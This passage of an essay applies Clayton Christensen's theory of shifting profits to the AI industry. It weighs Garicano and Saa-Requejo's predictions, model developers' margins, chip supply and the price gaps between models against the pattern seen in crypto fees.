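Gross margins also leave out research costs. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite Anthropic's forecast of a $559 million operating profit on $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. That is a margin of about 5%, even though serving customers took only a small part of the revenue. They expect developers to keep spending their earnings on the next model, because the cost of training a leading model has risen about 2.4 times a year since 2016.

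### Christensen's account of shifting profits

The business scholar Clayton Christensen set out a more general theory of where profits go in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), written with Michael Raynor. When a product becomes good enough for most customers and its suppliers become interchangeable, those suppliers earn less. Profits then tend to move to a neighbouring stage of production where the product still isn't good enough and a company can earn more by improving it. Personal computer makers, for example, assembled similar machines from standard parts and earned thin margins, while Microsoft and Intel made large profits from the operating system and the processor.

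Crypto fees have followed this pattern quite closely. Recording a transaction became cheap, and applications began to collect most of the fees. Then exchanges multiplied, and companies with access to customers started to take a larger share.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo make a similar prediction for AI. They think model developers are stuck between customers who can easily switch and chip suppliers that nobody can replace. At the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, AI processors accounted for 9% of the output of one advanced production process in 2025, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a forecast of 90% for 2027. They expect the rest of the value to go to organisations that redesign their work around AI. For example, a tax authority could already use a model to find suspicious returns, but officials must justify each decision legally and defend it on appeal, so a better model would help them only a little.

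This is less encouraging for application companies than it sounds. If the tax authority redesigns its own work, it may keep most of the benefit and pay very little for software. Moure and colleagues also expect profits to move towards applications, but they think the large technology platforms are already trying to capture those profits by collecting information about users and their projects.

The weak point in applying Christensen's theory is the assumption that models have become interchangeable. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect open-weight models to hold prices down, but by their own figures a million output tokens cost $1.15 from the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 and $25 from Claude Opus 4.6. The pressure on prices can't be very strong if customers will pay almost 22 times as much. The theory also doesn't predict which neighbouring stage will gain, and customers may gain instead, through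 lower prices, as with the fibre-optic networks that Narayanan and Kapur describe.

Christensen's theory still seems to fit AI better. Monegro's thesis matches today's market values, but its explanation depends on shared data and a token, which AI lacks. Christensen's theory explains why model developers would move into applications as competition between models increases. It also suggests that who makes the money will vary by task. If a cheap model can sort a company's routine email well enough, its developer can't charge much, and the money should go to the application or stay with the customer. But if only the newest model can find a dangerous clause in a contract, its developer can charge a lot until a cheaper one catches up. This fits the OpenRouter figures, in which most tokens go to cheap models and most of the money goes to expensive ones. The theory would look much weaker if the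 price gap between models nearly disappeared and developers still earned high margins from selling access to them.
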